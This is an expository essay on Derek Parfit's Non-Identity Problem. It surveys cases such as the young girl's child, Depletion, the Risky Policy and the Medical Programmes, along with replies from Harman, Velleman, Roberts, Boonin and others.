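# Parfit's Non-Identity Problem in Part Four of Reasons and Persons

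## Why our choices change who will exist, and the young girl's child

The Non-Identity Problem in moral philosophy concerns choices that affect both how well future people will live and which people will exist. Derek Parfit named the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His first example is a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life, which has bad effects throughout his life. His life is still worth living, meaning that it is good for him on balance. If the girl had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start.

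Most people think the girl should have waited, and the natural reason to give her is that waiting would be better for her child. In Parfit's imagined conversation, she says the decision is her own affair, even if it will be worse for her. Her advisers reply that it is not entirely her affair, since she ought to think of her child as well. She goes ahead and has a son. He has a life worth living and would never have existed if she had waited, so her decision does not seem to have been worse for him. The advisers seem to have given good advice for a false reason, and the Non-Identity Problem is the problem of finding the correct reason.

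Other philosophers also noticed this. In "Must God Create the Best?" (1972), Robert Adams argued that a God who created a less than perfect world need not have wronged anyone in it, because those creatures would not have existed in the best world. Parfit published versions of the problem from the mid-1970s on. Gregory Kavka called it the paradox of future individuals in a 1982 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Kavka also wrote there of the "precariousness" of existence, meaning that almost any change in what our parents or more distant ancestors did would have led to other people in our place. In his main example, a couple signs a contract, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The slave's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would very probably have had a different child.

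### When a person would never have existed

Parfit quotes a woman who finds it fascinating to speculate about who we would have been if our parents had married other people. He answers, "No one". Each of us grew from one ovum and one of the millions of sperm that might have fertilized it. If conception had happened a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilized the ovum. If it had happened more than a month earlier or later, the ovum would have been different too. Parfit suspects there may be no answer to whether a child from the same ovum and a different sperm would have been you, and he sets such cases aside. The version of the Time-Dependence Claim he relies on is that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would in fact never have existed.

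The words "in fact" matter because philosophers disagree about which properties a particular person could not have lacked. On the Origin View, which Saul Kripke made famous, Kant could not have grown from any other pair of cells. On what Parfit calls the Descriptive View, being Kant consists in having certain distinctive properties, such as having written the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant could then have had different parents, if some other couple had produced the child who wrote it. On the Backward Variation View, someone at one of Kant's lectures in 1780 could point at the speaker and claim that this man might have had a different past, including different parents, so long as that past led to his standing there looking just as he did.

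Parfit does not try to settle these disagreements about what is possible, and he needs only a claim about what would have happened. Someone who thinks that another couple *could* have had Kant can agree that no other couple *would* have had him if his mother had not conceived when she did. To deny this on the Descriptive View, one would have to believe that if Napoleon's mother had remained childless, another couple would have had a child who fitted his description and invaded Russia in 1812. Thinner descriptions also have implausible consequences. If being Kant consisted merely in being his mother's first child, then by the same reasoning Parfit, the second of three children, would have been his own younger sister if his mother had not conceived him when she did.

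Given the Time-Dependence Claim, Parfit sorts choices by what they do to the list of people who will ever live:

- Same People Choices change neither who will live nor how many.
- Same Number Choices change who will live but not how many.
- Different Number Choices change both.

Most moral thinking is about Same People Choices, and these can harm people who do not yet exist. Suppose a man leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. He has harmed the child, because if he had buried the glass safely, this same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. It is no excuse that the child did not exist when he left the glass, just as distance would be no excuse for someone who shot an arrow into a faraway wood and hit a person there.

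The difficulty with the girl's child arises because he could not have had the better start himself, not because he is a future person. Hers is a Same Number Choice, since she has one child either way, but the better start would have gone to a different child. The child in the wood is also a future person, but he could have gone home without a cut. Very many of our choices alter who will later exist, but where nobody can predict how, Parfit thinks we can ignore these effects and treat the choice as if it were a Same People Choice.

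### The argument against objecting

Suppose that the girl's decision is worse for nobody else, neither for her own parents nor for the people who will have to help her. Then her defense has this form:

1. If the girl had waited, the child she actually had would never have existed.
2. Living a life worth living is not worse for someone than never existing.
3. So the girl's choice was not worse for her child.
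4. What is bad must be bad for someone.
5. So there is no objection to the girl's choice.

Parfit still believes, after going through this reasoning, that the girl should have waited, and he reports that most people who consider the case do too. If they are right, part of the argument must be wrong. Parfit rejects step 4, the person-affecting view, which he thinks is defeated by Depletion, a case in which a whole community uses up its resources. The argument also relies on an unstated premise between steps 4 and 5, that an act with no bad effect is open to no objection. Someone who thought that the girl had violated her child's rights would deny that premise.

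Parfit admits that keeping the belief has an unwelcome implication. If it is true in 1990 that it would be better for the girl to wait, then it is true in 2020 that it would have been better if she had waited. It follows that things would have gone better if she had given birth to a different child instead of her son. This is an unpleasant thing to say about a man of thirty, but Parfit thinks that we can accept it, and that he could accept it if he were that man. It implies only that another child would probably have had a better life, not that the man's existence is bad. Nor does it follow that mother or son ought rationally to regret what she did. Parfit takes from Adams the point that her love for her actual child is enough to make her lack of regret reasonable.

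### Whether causing someone to exist can benefit him

Step 3 holds whether or not causing someone to exist can benefit him. If it cannot, having a life worth living is still no worse for a person than never having existed. If it can, the girl has benefited her son. In either case, she has not done what is worse for him.

David Heyd, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds the more radical view that it makes no sense to compare how well off a person is with how well off he would have been if he had never existed. On that view, the girl's choice cannot be worse for her son either. But Heyd also has to apply the point to children whose lives are miserable, and he concludes that creating them cannot harm or wrong them. Parfit's argument does not commit him to this conclusion, because step 2 covers only lives worth living.

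Parfit devotes an appendix to defending the idea that existence can be a benefit, because many people think this idea is obviously mistaken. They usually argue that we benefit someone only if we make him better off than he would otherwise have been at that time. Parfit applies this requirement to saving a man's life. The man would otherwise have been dead, so we meet the requirement only if being dead counts as a condition in which he is worse off. If it does not count, saving his life did not benefit him, which is absurd. If it does count, it is unclear why never existing should not count as well.

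The objectors can retreat to a weaker requirement, that we benefit someone only if we do what will be better for him. Saving a life meets this requirement, because dying can be worse for a person even if there is no later time at which he is worse off. Causing someone to exist does not, because never existing would not have been worse for him. Parfit grants this but suggests that starting to exist can be *good* for a person without being *better* for him than the alternative. How good it is depends on how good the life is. He also questions whether someone who benefited from having his life saved just after it started must deny that he benefited from having it started at all.

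Parfit claims only that this position is defensible, and his argument about the girl doesn't depend on it. The appendix does sharpen the puzzle, because if existence can be a benefit, then by having the child, the girl would benefit the person on whose behalf her advisers objected.

### What "her child" refers to

The advisers may feel tricked. They told the girl to wait because this would be better for "her child", and in one sense that was true. Before she has a child, the phrase can refer to any child she might have, and if she waits, the child she has will get a better start than the one she would have had now.

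Parfit agrees that the girl's choice was "worse for her child" on one reading, but denies that this reading explains the objection to her choice. He compares a general who always makes his the winning side. The general shows military skill if he does this by winning battles, but not if he does it by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, "worse for her child" sounds like the familiar objection that someone's choice is against the interests of another particular person. But once the girl has her son, "her child" naturally refers to him, and her choice was not worse for him. On the reading that makes the sentence true, the advisers are comparing two different children, and they need a new principle to explain why that comparison matters. Parfit proposes claim Q, a principle about the quality of lives in Same Number Choices.

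Caspar Hare, in *Voices From Another World* (2007), argued that concern for whoever fits a description is more respectable than this. Philosophers call it *de dicto* concern, as opposed to *de re* concern for a particular individual. Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, describes Hare's main example. Tess, a state safety officer, introduces tough seat belt rules. A year later, injuries in car accidents are less severe, and she congratulates herself. A critic objects that she made things much worse for last year's accident victims. Accidents depend on split-second timing, and most of these drivers would have had no accident if they hadn't spent five seconds fumbling with the clip before setting off. The critic may be right about those particular people, but Tess has still done her job, which was to make things better for accident victims, whoever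 they turned out to be.

Hare thinks a parent has a role of the same sort. His account is attractive because it gives the child a special complaint. If the girl's choice were wrong only because it made the world worse, anybody could complain about it. On Hare's account, her son can complain that she failed to show proper concern for her child, since he is her child.

Räsänen reports a good reply from David Boonin, who accepts the conclusion that such choices are not wrong. Perhaps Tess's job is to ensure that accident victims suffer less *harm* than other victims would have suffered. This is plausible, but it does not help with the girl, whose son has suffered no harm in the relevant sense. Or perhaps her job is to ensure that victims end up in better *health* than other victims would have. That does carry over to the girl, but it would also let Tess succeed by steering crashes toward fitter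 drivers. Similarly, a new doctor with twice as many applicants as places would have to take the healthiest, so that "my patients" were as healthy as possible.

Räsänen answers with the case of a water inspector who must send contaminated water to one of two districts. In the rich district, those who fall ill would drop from a health score of 100 to 90; in the poor one, from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks the inspector should spare the poor district, although the loss there is smaller, and infers that final health is sometimes what counts. But a simpler explanation of that verdict is that people who are already badly off have a stronger claim to protection. Everyone in both districts exists whatever the inspector does, so the case gives no special support to *de dicto* concern.

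Räsänen appeals to the Asymmetry to explain why having children resembles the water case and not the doctor case. The Asymmetry is the common belief that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. The girl's son is not miserable, so it is hard to see how this belief gives a reason against having him, and Boonin's dilemma seems to remain.

### Loosening the tie between identity and origin

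A bolder response is to deny step 1 and hold that the later child could have been, or could count as, the same child. In *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy*, Samuel Kahn (2025) attacks the widespread assumption that nobody could have had other parents. He argues that if a single letter of junk DNA mutated as two gametes fused, it would be implausible to think that a different embryo resulted. He also imagines vast stores of frozen sperm and eggs from which later generations might produce the same people who would have lived anyway. He thinks it doesn't matter that this is unlikely, because the assumption must be a necessary truth to support the Non-Identity Problem.

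That last point looks wrong when applied to Parfit, who was careful to claim only what would in fact have happened. Kahn ties harm to whether the person is better off in a "nearby" possible world, and a world in which the same egg and sperm meet years later is not near the girl's. Technology can change which choices raise the problem. Kahn notes that Parfit's example predates egg freezing. A girl who had stored the right egg and sperm might have had the same son at 25. Her advisers' original complaint would then have been correct.

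In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, Wolf (2009) proposes that "identity" is vague and has several senses, and that which sense we should use depends on our purposes. If a will leaves money to "John and Mitzi's fourth child", the month in which they conceive that child does not matter. Wolf thinks that, for moral purposes, we should likewise identify future people by the place they will occupy. He claims that the Time-Dependence Claim is false on the sense of "identity" that often matters morally, not that it is false on every sense. In his example, a man rolls boulders down a mountain for fun and crushes a hiker's foot. The man owed it to anyone who might be on the path, whatever their genes, not to do this.

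That is true, but the hiker is like the child in the wood, because without the boulder the same person would have walked on with two good feet. The description "whoever is on the path" identifies whom the man had to consider, and the harm is an ordinary harm to her. In the case of the girl's son, the description refers to one boy in one outcome and to somebody else in the other. Wolf also chooses his sense of "identity" because it fits the view that the different possible identities of future people make no moral difference, so he cannot use it to show why they make none.

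Other philosophers have tried to do this with more elaborate metaphysics. Wrigley (2012), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses David Lewis's counterpart theory. On that theory, what could have happened to you depends on what happens, in other possible worlds, to people who resemble you in the relevant ways. Which resemblances are relevant varies with the context, so a child from different gametes might count as your counterpart. Williams (2013), taking a similar approach to prenatal harm, distinguishes biological, environmental and decisional counterpart relations. Shamik Dasgupta argued in 2018 that where we see one child there are many entities, which differ in the conditions under which they would have existed. On this view, we switch from one of these entities to another without noticing when we require that a bad choice be bad for someone who exists, and that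 this person would also have existed if we had chosen otherwise.

One of these theories may be the correct account of identity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia raises a different worry, which it calls an explanatory gap. Step 1 was interesting because people wanted to explain the wrong by what the girl did to her son. David Wasserman points out that if we look only at the particular child, his difficulties may seem a "perfectly acceptable price to pay" for the only life he could have had. Calling the other child his counterpart does not change what happened to the son. A counterpart theorist can tell him that he would have been better off if his mother had waited. But this is true because some other boy would have had a good start, and it is hard to see why the son should count that as his own loss.

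## Depletion and the Risky Policy: can later people be harmed or wronged?

A teenager who decides when to have a child determines whether one particular person will exist, and a community that chooses an economic policy can eventually determine this for everyone in it. Parfit supposes that one of two policies would raise the standard of living slightly over the next century. This would change the details of people's lives, so some would marry different people, and even couples who would have married anyway would conceive their children at different times. As those children had children of their own, the share of people who owe their existence to the policy would keep growing. Parfit thinks it plausible that after three centuries nobody in the community would have been born if it had chosen the other policy. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody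 had invented railways and cars.

In Depletion, a community uses up certain resources instead of conserving them, and people live slightly better for three centuries. For many centuries after that, people live much worse than people would have lived under Conservation, because they have to find alternatives to the resources their ancestors used up. In what Parfit calls Greater Depletion, these later people live about as well as we will on average over the next century. In Lesser Depletion, they live much better than we do now, though still much worse than people would have lived under Conservation. In both versions their lives are worth living and none of them would have existed under Conservation, so the choice is worse for nobody who ever lives. Parfit thinks that such a large drop in the quality of life must still give us some moral reason not to choose Depletion.

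Parfit adds the Risky Policy for anyone who doubts that Depletion has a bad effect. A community buries nuclear waste where there is no risk of an earthquake for the next few centuries, and this makes people somewhat better off for about a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation. It gives thousands of people an incurable disease, which has no effects until it kills them at about age 40. The radiation affects only people who were not yet conceived when it escaped. Their lives are worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had chosen the Safe Policy. So the Risky Policy is not worse for them either, but it is very hard to deny that killing thousands of people is a bad effect.

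It also seems natural to say that the community harms these people or violates their rights. Parfit agrees that we can deserve blame for harming someone even if we turn out to have done him a favor. Suppose I drive carelessly and injure you so badly that you lose a leg, and a year later this saves you from being conscripted and killed in a war. I am still to blame, because I could not have known this would happen. A government that had never heard of the Non-Identity Problem would also be to blame, since it would believe its policy might be terrible for particular future people. But a government that understood the problem would know in advance that its choice would not be worse for the victims, so it is harder to say what it would be doing wrong. Parfit even suggests that, if nobody finds a better objection, it may be best to conceal the problem from those who decide about nuclear energy.

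### Rights that nobody could fulfill

One might object that the 14-year-old girl violated her son's right to a good start in life. She could not have given him a good start, so perhaps she did not violate this right. But one could still object that it is wrong to create someone who you know will have a right that nobody can fulfill.

Parfit answers with a letter to *The Times*. A British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man wrote in to protest. His mother had been 14 when she had him, and his early years had been hard for them both, but he was now glad to be alive. He was outraged at the idea that his birth was a mistake. Parfit thinks the politician was implying that the mother should have waited and had a different child, and that we should accept this. But he does not think the man's right to a good start can explain why she should have waited, because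 the man could say, "I waive this right". Parfit compares him to a man who has a right to privacy and asks a woman to marry him. She does not violate his right by accepting.

The comparison is imperfect, because the man proposes before she accepts, whereas a child can waive a right only long after his mother has acted. Parfit also admits that he cannot assume that everyone would waive it. David Velleman goes further in *Persons in Prospect*, arguing that being glad to exist does not waive the right. A child can be glad that he was born and still think that his mother should not have had a child at 14. He is glad because he is attached to himself, the particular person he knows. This attachment did not exist when his mother made her decision, so it could not have been a reason for her to have him. According to Velleman, a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and parents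 who ignore this show too little concern for the importance of human life. He compares them to officials who cause an accident by saving money on public safety. Even if the victim was about to die of a terminal illness, so that the accident did not harm his interests, the officials have still wronged him.

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights even if it is better for him. In his example, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life but violates his right against discrimination. Like the careless driver, the agent did not know what would happen, but the refusal would still have been insulting and unfair if the agent had known about the crash and refused because of Smith's race anyway.

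Woodward's example shows that a benefit need not cancel a violation of rights, but a community that depletes its resources does not insult anyone in this way. For cases like the Risky Policy, Woodward proposes that people have a right that others not knowingly pursue policies that will kill, injure or poison them, at least when those others have a safer alternative and no weighty justification. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, objects that Woodward chooses his rights to fit the verdicts he wants. He denies that people have a right against an amputation they need to survive, so it is unclear why they would have a right against radiation without which they could not have existed.

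Appealing to rights of this kind may also imply that too many acts are wrong. If everyone has a right not to be born a slave, the couple who sell their child in Kavka's example violate it, but so does an enslaved couple who cannot escape and decide to have a child. It is hard to believe that the enslaved couple act wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Liberto (2014) avoids this result by objecting to exploitation instead, since only Kavka's couple exploit their child. But this objection is hard to extend to Lesser Depletion, where the supposed victims are much better off than the people supposedly exploiting them.

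In his own argument about Lesser Depletion, which does not depend on waivers, Parfit imagines that the same people would live in the distant future whatever we did. Depleting resources would then deny these people very great benefits for the sake of small benefits to ourselves. That would be a real objection, and it would come from beneficence, our general moral reason to benefit people and protect them from harm. It would hardly be an objection about rights, since these people would be much better off than we are. In the real world, even the objection from beneficence disappears, because Conservation would not have benefited the people who will live if we deplete. Parfit concludes that the fault lies in our principle of beneficence. Since rights did not explain the objection in the imaginary case, we should not expect them to provide one in the real case.

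### Jane, Ruth and Ann

Parfit also compares two women whose children are likely to die young. Jane has a congenital disease that will kill her painlessly at about 40, and any child of hers will have it too. She cannot adopt, and she chooses to have a child, whose life will be worth living. Ruth's situation is the same, except that her disease kills only males. She could pay for in vitro fertilization and be certain of having a daughter. To save the expense, she takes a one-in-two risk and has a son, who will die at about 40.

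Jane's child and Ruth's son suffer the same fate, but the objection to Ruth's choice is clearly stronger because Ruth, unlike Jane, could have had a different child who would not have died young. A right to a full life cannot be the whole objection, since it would apply equally to both women. Parfit infers that the objection to Ruth's choice must partly concern this possible child, who has no rights because she never exists. The community that chooses the Risky Policy is like Ruth, because it could have had different descendants whom radiation would not have killed.

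Parfit sharpened the comparison in his last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). Any child Sarah has will live to only 40. Clare's child will live to only 40 if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Parfit claims that most of us believe Sarah may have a child but Clare ought to wait. If so, what Clare does to her child by conceiving now cannot be what makes her act wrong, because Sarah does the same to hers. Parfit was more cautious in his argument about Jane, where he allowed that a child who did not waive his right might have some complaint against her.

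Velleman can explain the difference between Sarah and Clare. He thinks we owe our children the best start that we can give to *any* child we might have, which Sarah provides and Clare does not. But this makes the child's right depend on a comparison with other possible children, so Velleman has granted much of what Parfit wanted to establish. He adds that the actual child is the one who can complain. This is less convincing in Lesser Depletion, where people have far more than "good enough" circumstances, and it is odd to think that we wrong them by failing to produce even luckier people.

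Some philosophers think that the Risky Policy is worse than Ruth's choice because the community *kills* people, while Ruth's son inherits a disease. Harman reports that Matthew Hanser drew a similar distinction in 1990, holding that we are responsible for harms from our nuclear waste but that a mother is not responsible for a condition that causes a defect in her child. Parfit had already replied with the case of Ann, who cannot conceive without a treatment. The treatment will give her a healthy son, but there is a one-in-two chance that it will also give her a dormant infection, which she will pass to him in twenty years and which will kill him at about 40. She takes the treatment and later infects him. Her choice kills her son in a way that Ruth's does not, but both women accepted the same risk of the same early death, and it is hard to see why Ann's act is worse.

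### Harming someone without making him worse off

The assumption that harm must be comparative affects wrongful-life suits, in which someone sues on behalf of a child born with a serious genetic or chromosomal disorder. The claim may be that doctors failed to warn the parents of the risk or carried out the available tests badly. Competent doctors could have helped the parents to have a different, healthier child, but could not have cured this one. The law of negligence requires that the defendant made the plaintiff worse off, and the child's life is usually worth living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most courts have therefore felt forced to reject the child's claim, however careless the doctors were.

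Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that harm need not be comparative. If someone drops you a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, the gift harms you, even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. On her view, as Velleman describes it, a harm is a condition that a person must endure passively, against his will. Nobody asks to be born, so we impose the burdens of life on children without their consent. Velleman himself denies that creating someone can either harm or benefit him.

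Harman's account is simpler and applies directly to nuclear waste. She holds that an act harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if she would not otherwise have existed. Harman does not need to show that such harms always outweigh the benefits of being alive. She counts the reasons on both sides of a policy that would release radioactive pollution:

- If we adopt it, the people who then exist will enjoy many benefits, and we will avoid some inconvenience.
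- If we reject it, different people will exist and enjoy roughly the same benefits, without the illness and deformity.

The benefits to the two groups roughly cancel, which leaves serious harm to weigh against some inconvenience. Adopting the policy is therefore wrong.

Parfit anticipated part of this. A surgeon who cuts a patient open harms him in the ordinary sense, and English law once regarded surgery as "justifiable grievous bodily harm". But if the operation is better for the patient and he does not object, the surgeon does not harm him in what Parfit calls a morally relevant sense. The Risky Policy is similar if causing someone to exist can benefit him, since it gives its victims lives whose value outweighs their early deaths. If causing someone to exist cannot benefit him, the policy is still not worse for its victims.

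Harman replies that the surgeon does harm the patient, and is justified because the patient would otherwise suffer a worse harm of the same kind. Benefits that merely accompany a harm do not justify it so easily. She imagines a man whose imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life was better overall, and who does not wish it had not happened. The Nazis still wronged him terribly. This is a good counterexample to the claim that we can wrong people only by making them worse off. It is less clear that the harm explains why he was wronged, since the Nazis also imprisoned him without his consent, while the Risky Policy coerces nobody. Harman agrees that consent matters here, but thinks that how awful the camp was for him also explains part of the wrong.

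Harman also answers Parfit's comparison of the two mothers. In her version, Tammy will have a deaf child if she conceives now and a hearing child if she waits two months, whereas any child Patty has will be deaf. Both women harm their children, in Harman's sense, but Patty has a much better excuse, because her only alternative is to have no child of her own. Harman points out that harm never makes an act wrong by itself, since the reasons for the act always matter too. This seems right, and if so, the fact that Tammy and Patty do the same harm doesn't show that harm is irrelevant. But Tammy's excuse is weak because she could have given "parallel" benefits to a different child, so Harman's argument, like Velleman's, relies on the people who would have lived instead. Unlike Parfit, she thinks the harm to the actual child is still the reason the act is wrong.

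Deciding what counts as harm is also difficult. Molly Gardner proposes that a condition harms someone if she would be better off existing without it. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, objects that this implies every parent harms their children. Mort would be better off if he were immortal, and Xavier would be better off with X-ray vision, so on Gardner's account their parents harmed them by conceiving them. Harman avoids this by comparing a person's condition with normal human health, which includes a normal lifespan. But her account hardly applies to Lesser Depletion, where people may all be healthy, live to a great age and be far richer than we are. Appeals to harm work best against the Risky Policy, which causes deaths, but Depletion is also supposed to be objectionable.

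### The slave child's chances

Melinda Roberts tries to show that many of these choices make the actual victim worse off, in the ordinary comparative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out her argument using Kavka's slave child, whom it calls Harry. The contract seems not to have been worse for Harry, because without it his parents would very probably have had a different child.

Roberts first points out that Harry *could* have existed without being a slave. No law of physics prevented the couple from refusing the contract and conceiving at exactly the same moment and in the same way. This was very unlikely, but just before the couple chose, it was also very unlikely that they would conceive Harry if they signed. They had no idea which sperm would fertilize which ovum, or exactly when.

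Suppose that Harry's chance of existing was one in a billion whether the couple signed or refused, and that his life would be worth 10 to him as a slave and 50 if he were free. The expected value for Harry is then ten billionths if they sign and fifty billionths if they refuse. The equal chances cancel out, so refusing is five times better for him. The usual argument goes wrong because it compares Harry's chance of existing if they sign, assessed *after* they have conceived him, with his chance if they refuse, assessed *before* they would have conceived anyone.

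One might object that the couple wanted a child only for the money, so Harry would have had no chance of existing if they had refused. Roberts replies that this is a prediction about what they would have done, while the question is what they could have done. Her argument is most open to doubt here. Harry cannot truly tell his parents that he would have been free if they had refused. He can say only that, given what they knew, refusing offered him better prospects. This is still a real complaint, and every other child they might have conceived could have made it too.

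The argument extends to Depletion and the Risky Policy, because any particular person born centuries from now has a minute chance of existing whatever we choose. It does not work when the better option rules out the actual person. If the 14-year-old girl waits several years, her son has practically no chance of existing, rather than a minute one. The same is true of Clare's child if she waits two months, and of Ruth's son if she pays to have a daughter. The argument also does not apply to wrongful-life cases in which the child could not have existed without the disorder. Roberts and David Wasserman suggested in 2017 that we may be less sure that people act wrongly when the burden is unavoidable in this way. That is plausible about Sarah but much less so about Clare, who could have avoided the problem by waiting.

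### Accepting that nobody acts wrongly

A few philosophers accept the conclusion that others try to avoid. David Heyd denies that creating a person can wrong that person, and he puts such choices in a separate category, the "genethical", in which acts are neither permissible nor wrong. He adds that these choices often harm others. If I leave broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child, I may harm my neighbor's child even if I cannot harm my own. This makes his view easier to accept in many real cases, but not in Depletion, where everyone who lives badly owes their existence to the choice.

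Boonin accepts only that the choices are not wrong when the resulting lives are worth living. His main example is Wilma, who could take a pill every day for two months and then conceive a sighted child, but conceives a blind one now to avoid the inconvenience. He admits it is implausible to say she does nothing wrong. This is even harder to say about a society that chooses a risky energy policy and so kills tens of thousands of people for a slightly higher standard of living. But he thinks every other solution is worse. Risberg (2022), in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, argues that Boonin's solution also faces a problem with lives that are not worth living, because it implies a person-affecting view. Roberts (2019), in *Why Wear Blinders?*, calls his approach too narrow. As Boonin describes her objection, even if he is right about choices between two options, his answer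 does not extend to choices among three.

Boonin explains the contrary intuition as a mistake. When someone's act leaves people badly off, it has usually made them worse off. Non-identity cases are strange exceptions, and we find this hard to keep in mind, so we still see a victim where there is none. If this were the whole explanation, the intuition should weaken as people become familiar with the cases. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who have the distinction clearly in mind still think that Depletion is wrong. Parfit thought so for more than thirty years after publishing the case, though he acknowledged that some people who had thought about it disagreed.

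Boonin does not deny that Wilma makes things go much worse. He compares her to someone who could save a distant child's life by giving a fairly small sum to an aid agency but doesn't. Many of us think that it would be better to give, but not wrong to keep the money. Parfit answers that this changes the subject to how much morality can demand of us. We can imagine that waiting would not be worse for Wilma or anyone else and would violate no one's rights. Parfit thinks it would then be wrong for her to have the blind child. Boonin has to say that it is permissible for her to make things go much worse for no gain, and the comparison with charity no longer supports him.

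## Whether it matters who is affected, and the search for Theory X

Boonin and Parfit agree that Wilma makes things go worse by having a blind child now, although she makes nobody worse off. Parfit explains why the outcome is worse with his Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. According to Q, if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, it would be bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Wilma will have one child either way, and a child she had later would probably be better off, so Q implies that her choice has a bad effect. Q implies the same about the 14-year-old girl's choice, and about Depletion if both policies lead to the same number of people.

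A policy that changes who marries whom will almost certainly also change how many children are born, and Q does not apply if the number of people in the two outcomes differs even by one. Parfit restricted Q in this way because people can accept it for different reasons. Someone who thinks that total well-being matters and someone who thinks that the average matters will always agree when the numbers are equal, but they can disagree when the numbers differ. Theory X would have to explain what justifies Q and also cover the cases where Q does not apply.

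Q also leaves open how bad the effect is. Someone could accept Q and still think that Depletion would be worse if the same people would have lived under Conservation and been better off. Parfit disagrees. On his No-Difference View, a bad effect is just as bad when, because of non-identity, it is worse for no particular person.

### The Medical Programmes

Parfit defends this view with a case about two rare conditions. If a pregnant woman has condition J, her child will have a certain disability unless doctors give her a simple treatment. If a woman has condition K when she conceives, her child will have the same disability. Doctors cannot treat K, but it always disappears within two months, so she can wait and have a different child without the disability. The disability is not trivial, but people with it have lives worth living.

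There is money for only one of two programs. Pregnancy Testing would find and treat women with J, and Preconception Testing would find women with K and advise them to wait before conceiving. Under either program, 1,000 children a year would be born without the disability instead of with it. If J and K are its only causes and 2,000 children a year are now born with it, either program would halve that number.

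If we cancel Pregnancy Testing, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that we could have prevented in those same children. If we cancel Preconception Testing, just as many children will have the disability, but they would never have existed if we had kept the program. So only cancelling Pregnancy Testing is worse for anyone. Parfit still thinks the programs are equally worthwhile, and he would prefer Preconception Testing if it worked in a few more cases.

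To argue for this, Parfit asks us to suppose that the children whose mothers had J never learn that doctors could have cured them. They are then no worse off than the children whose mothers had K. The other program would prevent just as many cases of disability as curing them would. So we should prefer to cure them only if they have a stronger claim to our help, but Parfit thinks they would merely be luckier.

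This will not persuade someone who thinks it matters what people lose, as well as how well off they end up. Cancelling Pregnancy Testing deprives particular children of something, even if other children would have been just as badly off. Replying that the loss doesn't matter because the two groups end up equally well off comes close to assuming the No-Difference View.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book, changes the case to bring this out. Suppose J is a disease of children that does no harm if doctors treat it by age eleven, but otherwise causes the disability after puberty. Adams expects most of us to prefer testing eleven-year-olds to testing women who plan to conceive, unless testing the women would be much more efficient. If so, Parfit's case shows at most that we think impersonally about people who are not yet born. This seems right, though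 we may favor the eleven-year-olds because they are already members of our community, rather than because they in particular would lose something.

### What surveys and experiments found

Parfit said only that he knew some people who rejected his view of the Medical Programmes and more who accepted it. In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) surveyed opinion on a real version of the case. The Zika virus can cause brain abnormalities in a fetus if a woman catches it while pregnant. Mosquito control protects children who would exist anyway, while contraception lets women delay pregnancy and have different children later. The researchers recruited readers of the online magazine *Aeon* in January 2017 and collected 763 valid responses. Half the respondents had a graduate degree, 47% had studied philosophy at university, and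 20% had already read about the Non-Identity Problem.

Most respondents preferred mosquito control, but this is weaker evidence against the No-Difference View than it seems, because 66% of them said that non-identity had not influenced their choice. Of those who preferred contraception, 95% said the same. Respondents could have chosen on the basis of contraception's other advantages and disadvantages. Doolabh and colleagues also counted 135 mentions of non-identity in the free-text answers. In 116 of these, the respondent said that it made no difference, in 5 that it made some difference, and in 14 that it was decisive.

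The answers about harm are harder to interpret. One thought experiment described a choice that would give future people worse lives but leave no particular person worse off. Most respondents thought the choice was wrong and harmful, and blamed those who made it. The researchers infer that these respondents either misunderstood the problem or did not think that harming someone requires making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who thinks the choice harms people has not endorsed Parfit's view that the effect is just as bad when it is worse for nobody.

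Two other studies used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another, who has no say. Kopec and Bruner, in *No Harm Done?*, designed a version to resemble identity-affecting choices and found that people behaved more selfishly in it. Many participants seemed to use a comparative notion of harm, though others did not. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota, in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, combined variations of the game with short written cases and found that people's choices fit the No-Difference View. An experimenter can change who receives money but cannot make a participant's existence depend on the game, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about Depletion. It is also unclear how much Parfit's argument should depend on what most people think. Doolabh and colleagues describe a reasonable middle position, compatible with Q, which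 they attribute to Jeff McMahan. On this view, impersonal benefits matter, but benefits to particular people matter more.

### Narrow and Wide Principles

Parfit says that if we accept the No-Difference View, it may follow that Theory X is not person-affecting at all. This follows only if causing someone to exist cannot benefit that person. In that case, the principle that it is bad to affect people for the worse agrees with Q in Same People Choices, but in Same Number Choices it implies that Depletion is not bad, or at least that it would be worse if it were bad for particular people. Someone who holds the No-Difference View rejects both implications and has no further use for the principle.

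If causing someone to exist *can* benefit that person, we can extend our ordinary principle of beneficence in several ways. Under the Narrow Principle, one outcome is worse than another if it would be worse for, or bad for, the people who would exist in it. The words "or bad for" cover a child whose life is miserable, without our having to claim that never existing would have been better for him.

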